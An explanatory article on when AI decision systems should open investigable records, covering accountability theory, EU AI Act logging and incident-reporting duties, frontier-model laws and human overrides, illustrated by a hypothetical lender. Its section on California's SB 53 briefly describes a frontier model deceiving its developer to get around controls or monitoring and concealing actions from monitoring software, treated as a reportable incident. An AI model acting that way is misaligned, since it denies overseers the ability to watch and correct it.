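# Which events in AI decision systems should create investigable records

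## What is an investigable record?

AI decision systems are computer systems that make decisions about people or organisations, or give a human the information to make them. Public bodies use them in welfare, housing and immigration, and companies use them in lending and hiring. Many use machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from past cases and applies them to new ones. These systems process many cases quickly, and often nobody looks at an individual decision again unless something draws attention to it.

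An investigable record is a separate, identified file on one event or decision, with enough preserved evidence for someone else to find out what happened and why. It may be needed when an applicant objects, a regulator asks a question, or an employee notices a result that makes no sense. No organisation can keep such a file on everything its systems do, so it needs a rule, called a trigger, that determines which events create one.

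### One refused loan

A hypothetical lender uses a model that decides most loan applications on its own. Borderline applications go to a loan officer, who sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision. Anyone unhappy with the outcome can object through a complaint line.

An event is something that happens at a definite time in or around the system. When a decorator applies for a loan and the model refuses her, the refusal is an event. Her earlier upload of a bank statement is also an event, as is the arrival of the refusal letter two days later.

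The lender's software adds a line to its log within a second of the refusal. A log is a time-ordered list of events that a system writes automatically, whether or not anything went wrong. The new line contains an application number, a time, the model's version, a score and an outcome. The software adds a line in the same form for every other applicant that morning.

The following week she calls the complaint line because the letter gives her annual income as about a quarter of what she earns. The lender opens a record for any complaint that disputes a fact, so a clerk creates a file with its own number, containing the log lines, the application data as the model received them, the letter and a note of the call. This file is the investigable record. Someone is now responsible for the evidence in it, and that evidence will survive the next routine deletion of old logs.

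Nobody has yet established what happened or why. That is the work of an investigation, which begins when a compliance officer opens the file and traces the income figure to software that reads bank statements and mistook three months' earnings for a year's. The officer could instead have found that the decorator was mistaken, or left the file unread.

People often use these four words interchangeably, which hides the gaps between the things they describe. An event may leave no trace in a log. If the loan officer settles a borderline case by telephone and types in only the result, no log contains the conversation. The problem can be worse with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that an agent's actions may leave no trace outside its own log, and that the agent often records its own approvals.

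A log cannot replace an investigable record. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) defines a bare log as one that holds only the fact of an action, its time and whether the rules permitted it. Anyone asking whether a human could have intervened must establish that a person had the authority to stop the action and enough time to use it, and a bare log shows neither. This argument depends on the definition of a bare log, so it would apply only partly to a lender whose logs hold more.

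*Brain API* (2026) measures how many of six questions that an auditor might ask afterwards can be answered from the record alone. On average, a reader could answer 6.0 of the six from a record of the whole decision, and 2.0 from the log of a conventional checker, which admits or rejects one request at a time. The size of the gap is probably overstated, because the system's developers ran the test and chose the questions, and two of the six concern alternatives that the conventional checker never receives. The direction is more credible, because a list of verdicts omits the options that weren't chosen.

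A record settles nothing until someone uses it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) argues that even an adequate record cannot turn a bad decision into a good one, but it lets an outsider work through the decision again later and discover the mistake. Zhao et al. hold that a claim remains undecidable while required evidence is missing, and that a person's intent cannot be determined even when every record is available. The lender's file, for example, can establish that the loan officer pressed "confirm", but not what she meant by it.

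The lender should also keep one file per event. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, a later article, lawsuit or regulator's response about the same event joins the existing entry (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). Likewise, if the decorator complains again or goes to court, the lender should add the new material to her existing file, because a second file would split the evidence.

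### Why anyone needs the record

Discussions of accountability usually start with a paper by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can then question the information or the conduct behind it and pass judgement, usually after the questioning, and the actor may face consequences.

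Under this definition, transparency alone is not accountability, because the lender could publish a full description of its credit model without any particular forum examining it. The record matters most at the second step, because a forum that has only the lender's own summary has little basis for questioning the lender.

Bovens was writing about European public institutions, but his scheme fits a private lender with some adjustment. The lender is the actor. The decorator can ask questions but has little power to impose consequences, while a court or a financial regulator has more. Two difficulties he describes also apply directly. In the problem of many hands, so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell who did what. The supplier of the statement reader, the team that built the model and the managers who set the cut-off score all contributed to the refusal. In the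 problem of many eyes, different forums want different information and judge by different standards. A regulator may ask whether the lender's refusals comply with the law, while the decorator wants to know where the income figure came from.

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) work out what records an organisation would have to keep to satisfy this model of accountability. They call the resulting property reviewability and base it on English administrative law, under which judges review the decisions of public bodies. The judges generally ask whether the process was correct, not whether the outcome was right. Applied to automated decisions, this approach shifts attention from the model to everything around it.

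The decorator's case shows why that matters. The model scored her correctly for the income it received. An explanation of the score would have shown that a low income counted against her, which was true but useless to her. It would have left out the upstream component that was at fault.

Cobbe and colleagues divide the life of an automated decision process into four stages. The last column below applies them to the lender.

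| Stage | Steps | What to keep | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Aims and reasons, assessments of risk, contracts and checks on suppliers | Why the lender automated refusals; its terms with the supplier of the statement reader |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Origin of the data, choice of proxies, training settings, test results | Which past loans trained the model; how it performed on self-employed applicants |
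| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Operating procedures, inputs and outputs, what human users saw and did, follow-on actions | The decorator's data, her score, the letter |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Reasons for each audit, findings, remedies, and what the organisation released to whom | The compliance officer's findings; the reply to the decorator |

Much of this material exists once for the whole system, and new material for each applicant comes mainly from the decision-making stage. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records from a system, which describe how it functioned, and records about a system, which describe how people commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it. A file on one refusal needs both kinds. It should contain the system's log lines and point to the test results and supplier contract that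 help explain them.

Raw material of this kind is common. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems, and 87% said that their organisation automatically records information about its system. The most common purpose, which 74% gave, was to monitor or improve performance. These are self-reports from an online panel, and they show only that logging is widespread. A log that engineers keep for tuning a model may contain nothing that the decorator or a court would want to know. Some of what a forum needs, such as the reason for a person's action, exists only if somebody writes it down, and 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping.

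Cobbe and colleagues consider it essential that an organisation record what actually happens. Manuals and workflow diagrams describe what should happen, and daily practice tends to differ from them. If a lender's procedure requires an officer to read every borderline file in full, that requirement is not evidence that an officer read any particular file.

Cobbe and colleagues argue against recording everything. It would require vast storage, the mass of personal data would create risks for the people it describes, and a reviewer with too much to sift through may understand less than one with a short file. They want organisations to keep information that is relevant to the likely forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever must read it. *Record Sufficiency* adds that decision records take time to write and expose the organisation that writes them. It proposes recording only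 the event itself if nothing about the decision was unsettled. A fuller record is worthwhile where outsiders will rely on the result and could read too much into it. The decorator's refusal would merit one if another lender could later take it as proof that she cannot repay.

### Five kinds of event

Five kinds of event are the main candidates for a record of their own.

- An override is a human's decision to reject, change or reverse what the AI system recommended or did.
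- A failed handoff is a transfer of a task or decision, from the AI system to a human or to another system, that never arrives, arrives too late or arrives without the information the receiver needs.
- A complaint is an objection to a decision, or to the way it came about, from someone it affects or from a person acting for them.
- A policy breach is an action by the system or its users that breaks a rule the organisation has adopted or must obey.
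- A high-risk decision is one that could seriously harm somebody if it were wrong, whether or not there is any sign that it is.

An officer at the lender who approves an applicant against the model's recommendation is overriding the model. A borderline application that sits in an inbox nobody reads is a failed handoff. The decorator's call is a complaint. If the model used postcodes after the credit committee had forbidden them, that would be a policy breach. A refusal that could lead to a family losing its home is a high-risk decision.

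Overrides, failed handoffs, complaints and policy breaches are all signs that something may have gone wrong. These signs can be misleading, since an officer can override a sound recommendation and a complainant can misremember her income. A high-risk decision is not itself a sign that something went wrong, so the only reason to open a file on it is the size of the possible harm.

Recording decisions only when there is a sign of a fault misses every faulty decision that nobody notices. Recording decisions by their stakes will catch some of those, but it also creates many files on decisions that were perfectly good, and it misses small decisions that are wrong in the same direction. For example, Cobbe and colleagues recall that regulators investigated Apple Card after complaints that its algorithm was giving men higher credit limits than women. A single credit limit is a modest decision, so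 a rule based on stakes alone would probably not have created a record of it.

### Near misses and the meaning of "incident"

Suppose the decorator's application had been borderline and the loan officer had spotted the wrong income before any letter went out. That would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Definitions of "AI incident" differ on whether it would also count as one.

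Aviation clearly distinguishes accidents, which involve substantial damage or loss of life, from incidents, which substantially raise the risk of an accident. *Defining an "AI Incident"*, from the AI Incident Database, gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out and an accident if it burns them. The AI field adopted the word "incident" without agreeing on this distinction.

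In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, rights and the legal obligations that protect them, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard, and Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards.

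The AI Incident Database counts near misses as incidents, but Atherton and McGregor require that something independent of the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event counts. The event usually doesn't count if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked.

The intercepted refusal is a hazard on the OECD's terms. Under the database's rule, it probably falls outside the definition altogether, because the guide treats human operators and workflows as possible parts of an AI system, and the loan officer's review is a safeguard that worked as the lender intended. The case for including it would be stronger if the decorator's accountant had caught the error instead.

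Other bodies' definitions differ in the same way. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that most policy definitions, including that of a "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act, centre on harm that has occurred, while several broader ones include potential harm. They list the boundary between an incident and a near miss among the field's unsolved problems. The two are hard to tell apart even in hindsight. In one set of 100 classified entries in the AI Incident Database, 41 are labelled "harm caused", 15 "near miss" and 44 "unclear/unknown".

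These definitions suit their purpose, which is to track harm worldwide from public sources. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a pipeline that analyses about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and keeps around 10 as incidents or hazards, though the same page elsewhere gives a daily average of 30. An organisation monitoring its own system also needs to learn from it. In what Bovens calls the learning perspective, accountability confronts people with information about their performance and pushes them to improve. A near miss provides such information without anyone having been harmed. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk fields routinely collect near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. If the lender used the OECD's definition of an incident as its trigger, it would open no file on the intercepted refusal, and the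 statement reader would go on misreading incomes until a refusal reached someone.

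## Which events must be recorded or reported by law?

The law already requires some of an organisation's triggers. In the European Union, these duties come mainly from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that places most of its demands on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III. Those purposes include judging whether individuals are creditworthy, so the hypothetical lender's model would be high-risk if the lender operated in the EU.

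The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system. A lender that builds and uses its own credit model is both. If the lender bought the model from a software company, that company would be the provider.

The Act requires high-risk systems to produce logs and providers to report serious incidents to an authority. Because these reports go outside the organisation and cover only a narrow class of events, the Act mostly leaves organisations to decide when to open an investigable record of their own.

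### What the system must log

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, it must be able to record events that are relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider with post-market monitoring, which means tracking how the system performs after its release
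- monitoring the system's operation while the deployer uses it.

According to the notes on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a substantial modification is a change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, and that the provider did not plan for when it first assessed the system against the Act.

Apart from some minimum contents for remote biometric identification, Article 12 doesn't list the events to be logged. The provider has to work out which ones serve its purposes. At the lender, a new version of the software that reads bank statements could introduce a risk, so the log should show when the version changed. When a loan officer rejects the model's recommendation, that is evidence of how the system performs in use, so the log should probably show that as well. Article 12 mentions neither event. A provider could log only scores and outcomes without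 omitting anything the article names, but it would struggle to explain how such a log helps anyone monitor the system.

The article covers only what the system records automatically, so it excludes other events, such as the decorator's complaint, which arrived by telephone. A borderline application that sits unread in an officer's inbox may not appear in the system's log either.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. The decorator complained within a week, so the lender still had the logs. An applicant who discovered the same mistake after eight months might find that the lender had lawfully deleted them. A trigger that depends on logs must therefore operate before they are deleted.

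### Which incidents the provider must report

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
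- serious harm to property or the environment.

Only the entry on fundamental rights has no severity threshold. Based on the wording alone, a single discriminatory credit limit could qualify, even if the sum were small.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out the full procedure. The provider reports to the national body that supervises products on the market (the market surveillance authority) in the country where the incident occurred. It must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people in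 several member states.

A provider that needs longer to gather the facts may send an incomplete report and follow it with a complete one. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A well-meaning engineer at the lender could easily break this rule by repairing the statement reader on the day the fault came to light. If the engineer kept no copy of the old version, nobody could later reproduce the misreading.

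The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) notes that these can include recalls and bans. The law firm adds that a provider that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

It is unclear whether the lender would have to report the decorator's refusal. Under the draft guidance that Latham & Watkins describe, an indirect link between the system and the harm is enough. One of its examples is a loan denial based on a flawed AI assessment, which is very close to her case. But the refusal must also have led to one of the listed outcomes, and the only plausible one is an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations. A misread bank statement is not obviously such an infringement. The argument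 would be much stronger if the software misread women's statements more often than men's, but the lender could not discover that from her file alone.

It is also unclear when the 15 days begin, because they run from when the lender becomes aware of the incident, and Article 73 does not define awareness. Suppose the decorator calls on 1 March and the compliance officer finds the fault on 20 March. If the lender became aware when she called, the deadline has already passed, but if it became aware when the officer understood what had happened, it has until early April. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports broad criticism from industry that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. Until the terms are clearer, the lender would be wise to note in the file what each person learned and when.

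Article 73 requires the provider of an Annex III system to report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations if other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting obligations on the provider. The provider reports everything else under that other law. This would make little difference to the lender, because its errors are unlikely to cause deaths or disrupt a power grid.

If the loan officer had caught the error before the letter went out, the lender would not have had to report it, because a near miss is not a serious incident.

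### When the European duties start

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as the lender's, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of their connection with regulated products. The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

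The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. These sections include Articles 12, 19 and 26, so the duties to build in logging and to keep the logs now apply from the later dates.

Article 73 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date under *Article 113*. It belongs to a different chapter, and the Omnibus neither amends nor postpones it. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) likewise gives that date for all remaining provisions that the Omnibus did not delay. Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the high-risk rules that legislators planned to delay, but it was writing when they had reached only a provisional agreement, and the final text does not support that reading.

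In practice, though, Article 73 seems to apply to very little before December 2027, because it concerns high-risk systems and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk (Section 1 of Chapter III). Article 111(2) also provides a grace period. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before the Chapter III rules start, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. Read literally, this would exempt a credit model that the lender was already using in October 2026 from both Article 73 and Article 12 until the lender significantly redesigned it after 2 December 2027. (Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) This reading is an inference from the wording, and an authority could take a stricter view.

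The official guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November. No final version had appeared by mid-2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The template that the Commission published in November 2025 is for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which fall under a separate reporting duty. The loan-denial example comes from the draft guidance, which the Commission could still change.

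Providers will wait longer for help choosing what to log. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans, including a voluntary template. If the Commission publishes on that date, the lender will have three months to compare its logs with the guidance before Article 12 applies.

### Rules for frontier developers

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also require incident reports, but only from frontier developers. These are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose models.

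SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents". As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the term covers four kinds of event. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their modification or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

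The deception category does not require that anyone be harmed. If a model concealed its actions from monitoring software and an engineer noticed before it did any damage, the developer might still have to report the incident. Such an incident resembles a near miss, but the requirement of increased catastrophic risk excludes most events that engineers would call near misses.

The developer has 15 days to report to the California Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The final RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version would have required the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage.

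None of this applies to the lender. Even if its statement reader ran on a frontier model, the model's developer would have the duty to report, and a wrongly refused loan would not be a critical safety incident.

| Law | Trigger | Who must act | Deadline | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Events relevant to identifying risks, post-market monitoring or monitoring in use | The provider builds in the logging; provider and deployer keep the logs | Automatic logging; retention for at least six months | Yes, if the provider treats them as relevant |
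| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident | The provider of a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No |
| California's SB 53 (New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition) | A critical safety incident | The developer of a frontier model | In California, 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only some deception by a model |

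### What past incidents reveal about compliance

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) provides some evidence on whether organisations already do what these laws describe. It compares real incidents with provisions of the AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

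The study began with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database. It kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 and excluded those that had little to do with governance after deployment, such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes, which left 480. An automated program then searched the news reports and database fields for signs that someone had met each of nine provisions. For instance, words about a recall or shutdown counted as evidence that an organisation had withdrawn its system.

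In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the post-market monitoring that Article 72 requires. They found no evidence of a report in 82.9% of the incidents to which they considered Article 73 applicable. Organisations seem to have withdrawn systems more readily than they monitored them, since 57.5% of incidents involved some kind of recall, suspension or removal, usually after outside pressure. Of the 219 incidents within the GDPR's scope, 92.2% had too little public documentation for any verdict.

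The figures do not measure how often organisations broke the law, although Mumtaz and colleagues call the incidents without evidence of monitoring "non-compliant". Articles 72 and 73 did not apply before August 2026, so the organisations behind these incidents generally had no such duty at the time. A journalist may also not know whether a company filed a confidential report with a regulator. The keyword method has not been tested against the judgement of legal experts, which Mumtaz and colleagues recommend as a next step. They state that only 0.4% of incidents contain evidence of a data protection impact assessment, but the basis for this figure is unclear because that provision is missing from their table of coded provisions.

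Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Of those 24, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders detected. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that organisations with good monitoring may simply be better run, and that the database probably misses faults that companies find and fix quietly.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the coding scheme used the method of detection as part of its evidence for compliance with Article 72. Incidents that internal monitoring detected were therefore likely to score well on monitoring, and much of the gap may come from the scoring itself.

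A simpler and more reliable finding is that journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings revealed 95% of these incidents. That share is bound to be high in a database built from public sources, and it would presumably fall if companies' own files were included. Still, an organisation that opened records only when its own software raised an alarm would have missed most of the failures that became public.

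### The dispute over near misses and minor incidents

Article 73 does not cover near misses, or malfunctions that do only minor harm and infringe no fundamental-rights obligation. Researchers disagree about whether mandatory reporting should go further. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in 2025 that organisations should have to report near misses and all incidents, whatever their severity.

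The best argument for mandatory reporting is that some harms look trivial one at a time but are severe in total. Suppose that forty lenders use the same software to read bank statements, and each wrongly refuses a few self-employed applicants a month. However good its records are, each lender sees only a handful of seemingly unrelated mistakes. Only someone who receives reports from all forty could notice that the same software is causing self-employed people to be denied credit.

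The usual objection to broad reporting is that it would burden both the organisations that write the reports and the authorities that receive them, particularly if a person has to read each one. This has some force in the EU, where slow progress in setting up national authorities was one reason for delaying the high-risk rules. An authority barely ready to handle reports of deaths and discrimination is unlikely to do much with thousands of reports about corrected income figures.

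The reporting burden would depend on the purpose of the reports, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. A report meant to support a full analysis of causes needs a lot of technical detail, but one that only flags a possible problem could be a few lines long. The lender might name the statement reader and its version, describe the misreading in a sentence, and leave the authority to ask for more if other lenders reported the same problem. Article 73 already allows a provider to submit an incomplete report first, so brief notices of minor incidents would not be a radical change.

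Even short reports would need a clearer definition of a near miss. Loan officers correct figures every day, and almost any of those errors could have harmed someone if no one had caught it. Without a clearer definition, one lender might report every correction and another none, and the authority could not compare the lenders.

Voluntary reporting avoids some of the burden, and Sidhu and colleagues note proposals to open it to the public, researchers and journalists. They also find little work on how to help people who lack technical knowledge. The decorator, for example, could report that the lender had her income wrong, but she had no way of knowing that software had read her bank statement, let alone which software.

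The objection about burden is much weaker for an organisation's own files. If the lender opens a record on a near miss, it has to write and store the file, but no authority has to read it. The lender also has a legal reason to set its internal trigger lower than the one in Article 73. It will often not know at first whether a refusal infringed anyone's rights, and if it waits until it is sure before preserving the evidence, it may lose the evidence and use up most of its 15 days.

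## When should a human override create a record?

An override is easy to detect. The hypothetical lender's software stores both the model's recommendation and the loan officer's decision, so it can flag every case where they differ. The flag does not show whether anything went wrong or who was at fault.

### What an override can mean

Suppose that the model recommends refusing four borderline applicants one morning, and the officer approves all of them.

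- The software misread one applicant's bank statement, and the officer corrected her income. The system was wrong.
- Another applicant had received a one-off bonus, which the officer took for part of his salary. The officer was wrong.
- A nurse showed the officer a signed contract for a better-paid job. The model has no field for future earnings, so the officer had information that the model lacked.
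- A taxi driver applied a week after the credit committee had decided to lend to taxi drivers again. Nobody had updated the model, so it was applying an old policy.

The log contains the same entries for all four overrides, "refuse" from the model and "approve" from the officer. But the lender should respond differently to each, by repairing the statement reader, training the officer, considering a new question on the application form and updating the model.

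Users sometimes override an alert to postpone a decision, not because they disagree with it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Users overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, the reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

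### Why the reason and the outcome both matter

A stated reason separates some of these cases, because a reviewer can check "new job contract" or "policy changed" against a document. But the officer who misread the bonus would sincerely report that the model had underestimated the applicant's income, and so would an officer who had caught a real mistake. To tell them apart, the lender has to go back to the bank statement or wait to see whether the applicant repays.

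A single repayment or default is weak evidence about an override, because borrowers sometimes default on sound loans and repay reckless ones. Outcomes are more informative when the lender groups them by the officers' reasons for overriding the model. If two hundred applicants whom officers approved because of new job contracts default no more often than applicants whom the model approved, the officers are probably adding something useful. This takes years to find out, so the lender has to keep the officers' reasons for longer than the six months for which the AI Act requires logs.

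Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, used reasons and outcomes together to study advisers at Georgia State University, who had software that flagged students at risk. The advisers logged 5,269 meetings, recorded their interventions from a list of 20 types and wrote 1,888 comments. The researchers tested whether an adviser's choice of intervention was still related to the student's later results after they accounted for the data available to an algorithm. If it was, the adviser may have been acting on information the algorithm lacked. They found this relationship for five types of intervention, which they estimate made up about two thirds of all the interventions carried out. The comments suggest that the extra information included money troubles, personal circumstances and career plans.

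The comparison with lending is loose because the advisers were choosing how to help, not overriding a recommendation. Schechtman and colleagues also prove that observational data alone cannot establish this kind of expertise, and passing their test is a necessary but not sufficient condition for it. A lender with good reason codes and repayment data would have evidence about its officers' judgement, but it couldn't be certain.

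### Do people override the right cases?

If staff override faulty recommendations more often than sound ones, an override is a useful sign of a fault. Some early field evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county gave its call workers a tool that scored each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The workers still decided whether to send an investigator, but the tool labeled the cases with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave those cases uninvestigated.

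Some of the scores were wrong, mainly because live database queries returned zeros instead of the true values. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the workers' decisions with both the displayed scores and the recalculated, correct ones. Its data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

Workers overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating, in 34% of all cases that had it and 43% of those that had it by mistake. The difference was larger where the tool had underestimated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators later offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the underestimated group, compared with 15% in the others. There was no such clear pattern for scores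 that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

The workers departed more often from the faulty scores, but they had two advantages that a loan officer may lack. They could see the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether staff who started later would do as well.

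Even with those advantages, a trigger based on overrides would have missed 57% of the mistaken labels, though some of those investigations may have been justified for other reasons. A single override also would not have revealed the fault, because it would have looked like ordinary professional judgement. A file showing the tool's inputs beside the records on the worker's screen could have exposed the false zeros.

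More recent evidence shows that departing from a score can be valuable even when the software works properly. Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial, reported in *Better Together?*, with a sample of 4,681 in which child-protection teams could consult a risk score and were free to ignore it. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this estimate relies on modelling because an algorithm-only group was legally and practically impossible. An agency that treated every departure from the score as a suspected fault would have investigated some of the judgement that made the tool useful.

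The evidence from courts is less encouraging. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It also cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would deviate from the algorithm's advice on sentencing. Black defendants received longer sentences, which suggests that bias may explain some of the deviations. A reviewer might find a judge's reasons plausible in any one case and see the pattern only by comparing many overrides.

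### Too many overrides to investigate

Hospitals have years of experience with overrides, because prescribing software warns clinicians about allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The appropriate share was at least 63.4% for allergy alerts but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. A reviewer can therefore learn little from an override without knowing which alert the clinician rejected.

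A drug alert interrupts a decision a clinician has already made, whereas the lender's model makes its recommendation before the officer decides, so override rates in lending could be much lower. But large numbers of overrides are equally hard to review in both settings.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* shows how many records a rule covering every override could create. Primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals generated 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in three years, after screening to reduce unimportant warnings. Prescribers accepted 40% and overrode the rest, nearly 15,000 alerts, or about 14 a day. The researchers examined 496 overrides, eight from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and judged 68.2% appropriate. If that share held for all the overrides, about 10,000 of the records would have been of sound decisions.

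The hospitals could not safely have ignored the overrides either, because the inappropriate ones in that sample exposed patients to heart damage, sharp falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. In the review by Poly and colleagues, all five studies that looked at harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

The obvious compromise is for the clinician or loan officer to pick a reason code from a short list, and for the organisation to open a full record only for certain codes. FICO, which sells credit scores, recommends in its *Model Management Best Practices* that lenders give every override a code and try to eliminate vague codes such as "general" or "miscellaneous".

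Codes work only if people use them honestly. Poly and colleagues collected reasons for overriding allergy alerts, including "provider approved", which shows little more than that an override took place, and "other" with no explanation. *Why do users override alerts?* explores using a large language model to summarise the comments that users type when they override an alert. That could make the comments easier to review in bulk, but it can't recover reasons that users didn't enter.

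Some overrides look like acceptances. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that many physicians who seemed to accept an alert later ordered the same prescription again, so the researchers counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. Similarly, a loan officer could accept the system's refusal, then re-enter the application with a higher income. To catch this, the lender's software would have to link repeat applications and flag changes to the inputs as well as to the result.

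If many people override the same recommendation, its design may be the cause. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that appeared whenever physicians opened a patient's medication review before the pharmacists had finished their part. A single record about that alert would have been more useful than one for each physician who dismissed it.

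### Approvals and refusals in lending

Lenders also sort overrides by direction. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US agency that insures deposits and supervises banks, defines the terms in its handbook for examiners, the *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024). In a low-side override, the lender approves an applicant who fails the scoring system's criteria. In a high-side override, the lender refuses an applicant the system would have approved, generally because damaging information has come to light. The nurse and the taxi driver benefited from low-side overrides.

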